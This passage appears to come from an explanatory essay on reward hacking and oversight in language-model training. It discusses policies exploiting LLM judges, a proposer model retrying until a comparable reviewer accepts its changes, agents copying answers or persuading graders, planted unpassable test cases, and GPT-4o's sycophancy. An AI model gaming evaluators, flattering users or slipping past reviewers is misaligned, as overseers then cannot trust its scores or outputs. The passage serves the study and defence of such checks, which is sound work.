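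Li and colleagues compared this method with four others on creative writing and roleplay, using the same training data and number of attempts. Its policies scored highest with all three judges and showed less exploitation. The comparison runs make this better evidence than an incident report. However, the assessment still relied on language models, and the designer can repair only the faults it recognizes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

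In Wahi's later system, fixed rules take priority over any model's judgment. One model proposes a change to a prompt, software checks the change against simple limits, and a second model of comparable ability reviews it. The system then runs the test cases and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. In roughly fifty rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the software checks and the review but made the results worse, and one of the six cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. A reviewer of comparable ability therefore approved harmful changes in ordinary use, although Wahi does not report how many harmful changes the reviewer stopped.

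The first model can also search, on a small scale, for a change the reviewer will accept. When the reviewer rejects a change, the first model sees the objections and can try again, up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

Test cases that the optimizer never sees help to distinguish real improvement from exploitation. In Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains are encouraging, but 19 cases are too few to be conclusive. Wahi held back no cases in sets of fewer than twenty. Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These planted cases detect an agent that has copied the answers, but not one that has persuaded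 the judge.

Human review caught the placeholder prompt, and human testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release. OpenAI released it anyway because the company gave more weight to the measurements. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when the measurements look good, and to testing specifically for sycophancy. Testers can recognize sycophancy once they know to look for it, but a moral argument selected through a long search may not seem wrong to them, and users who find it convincing will have no reason to complain.
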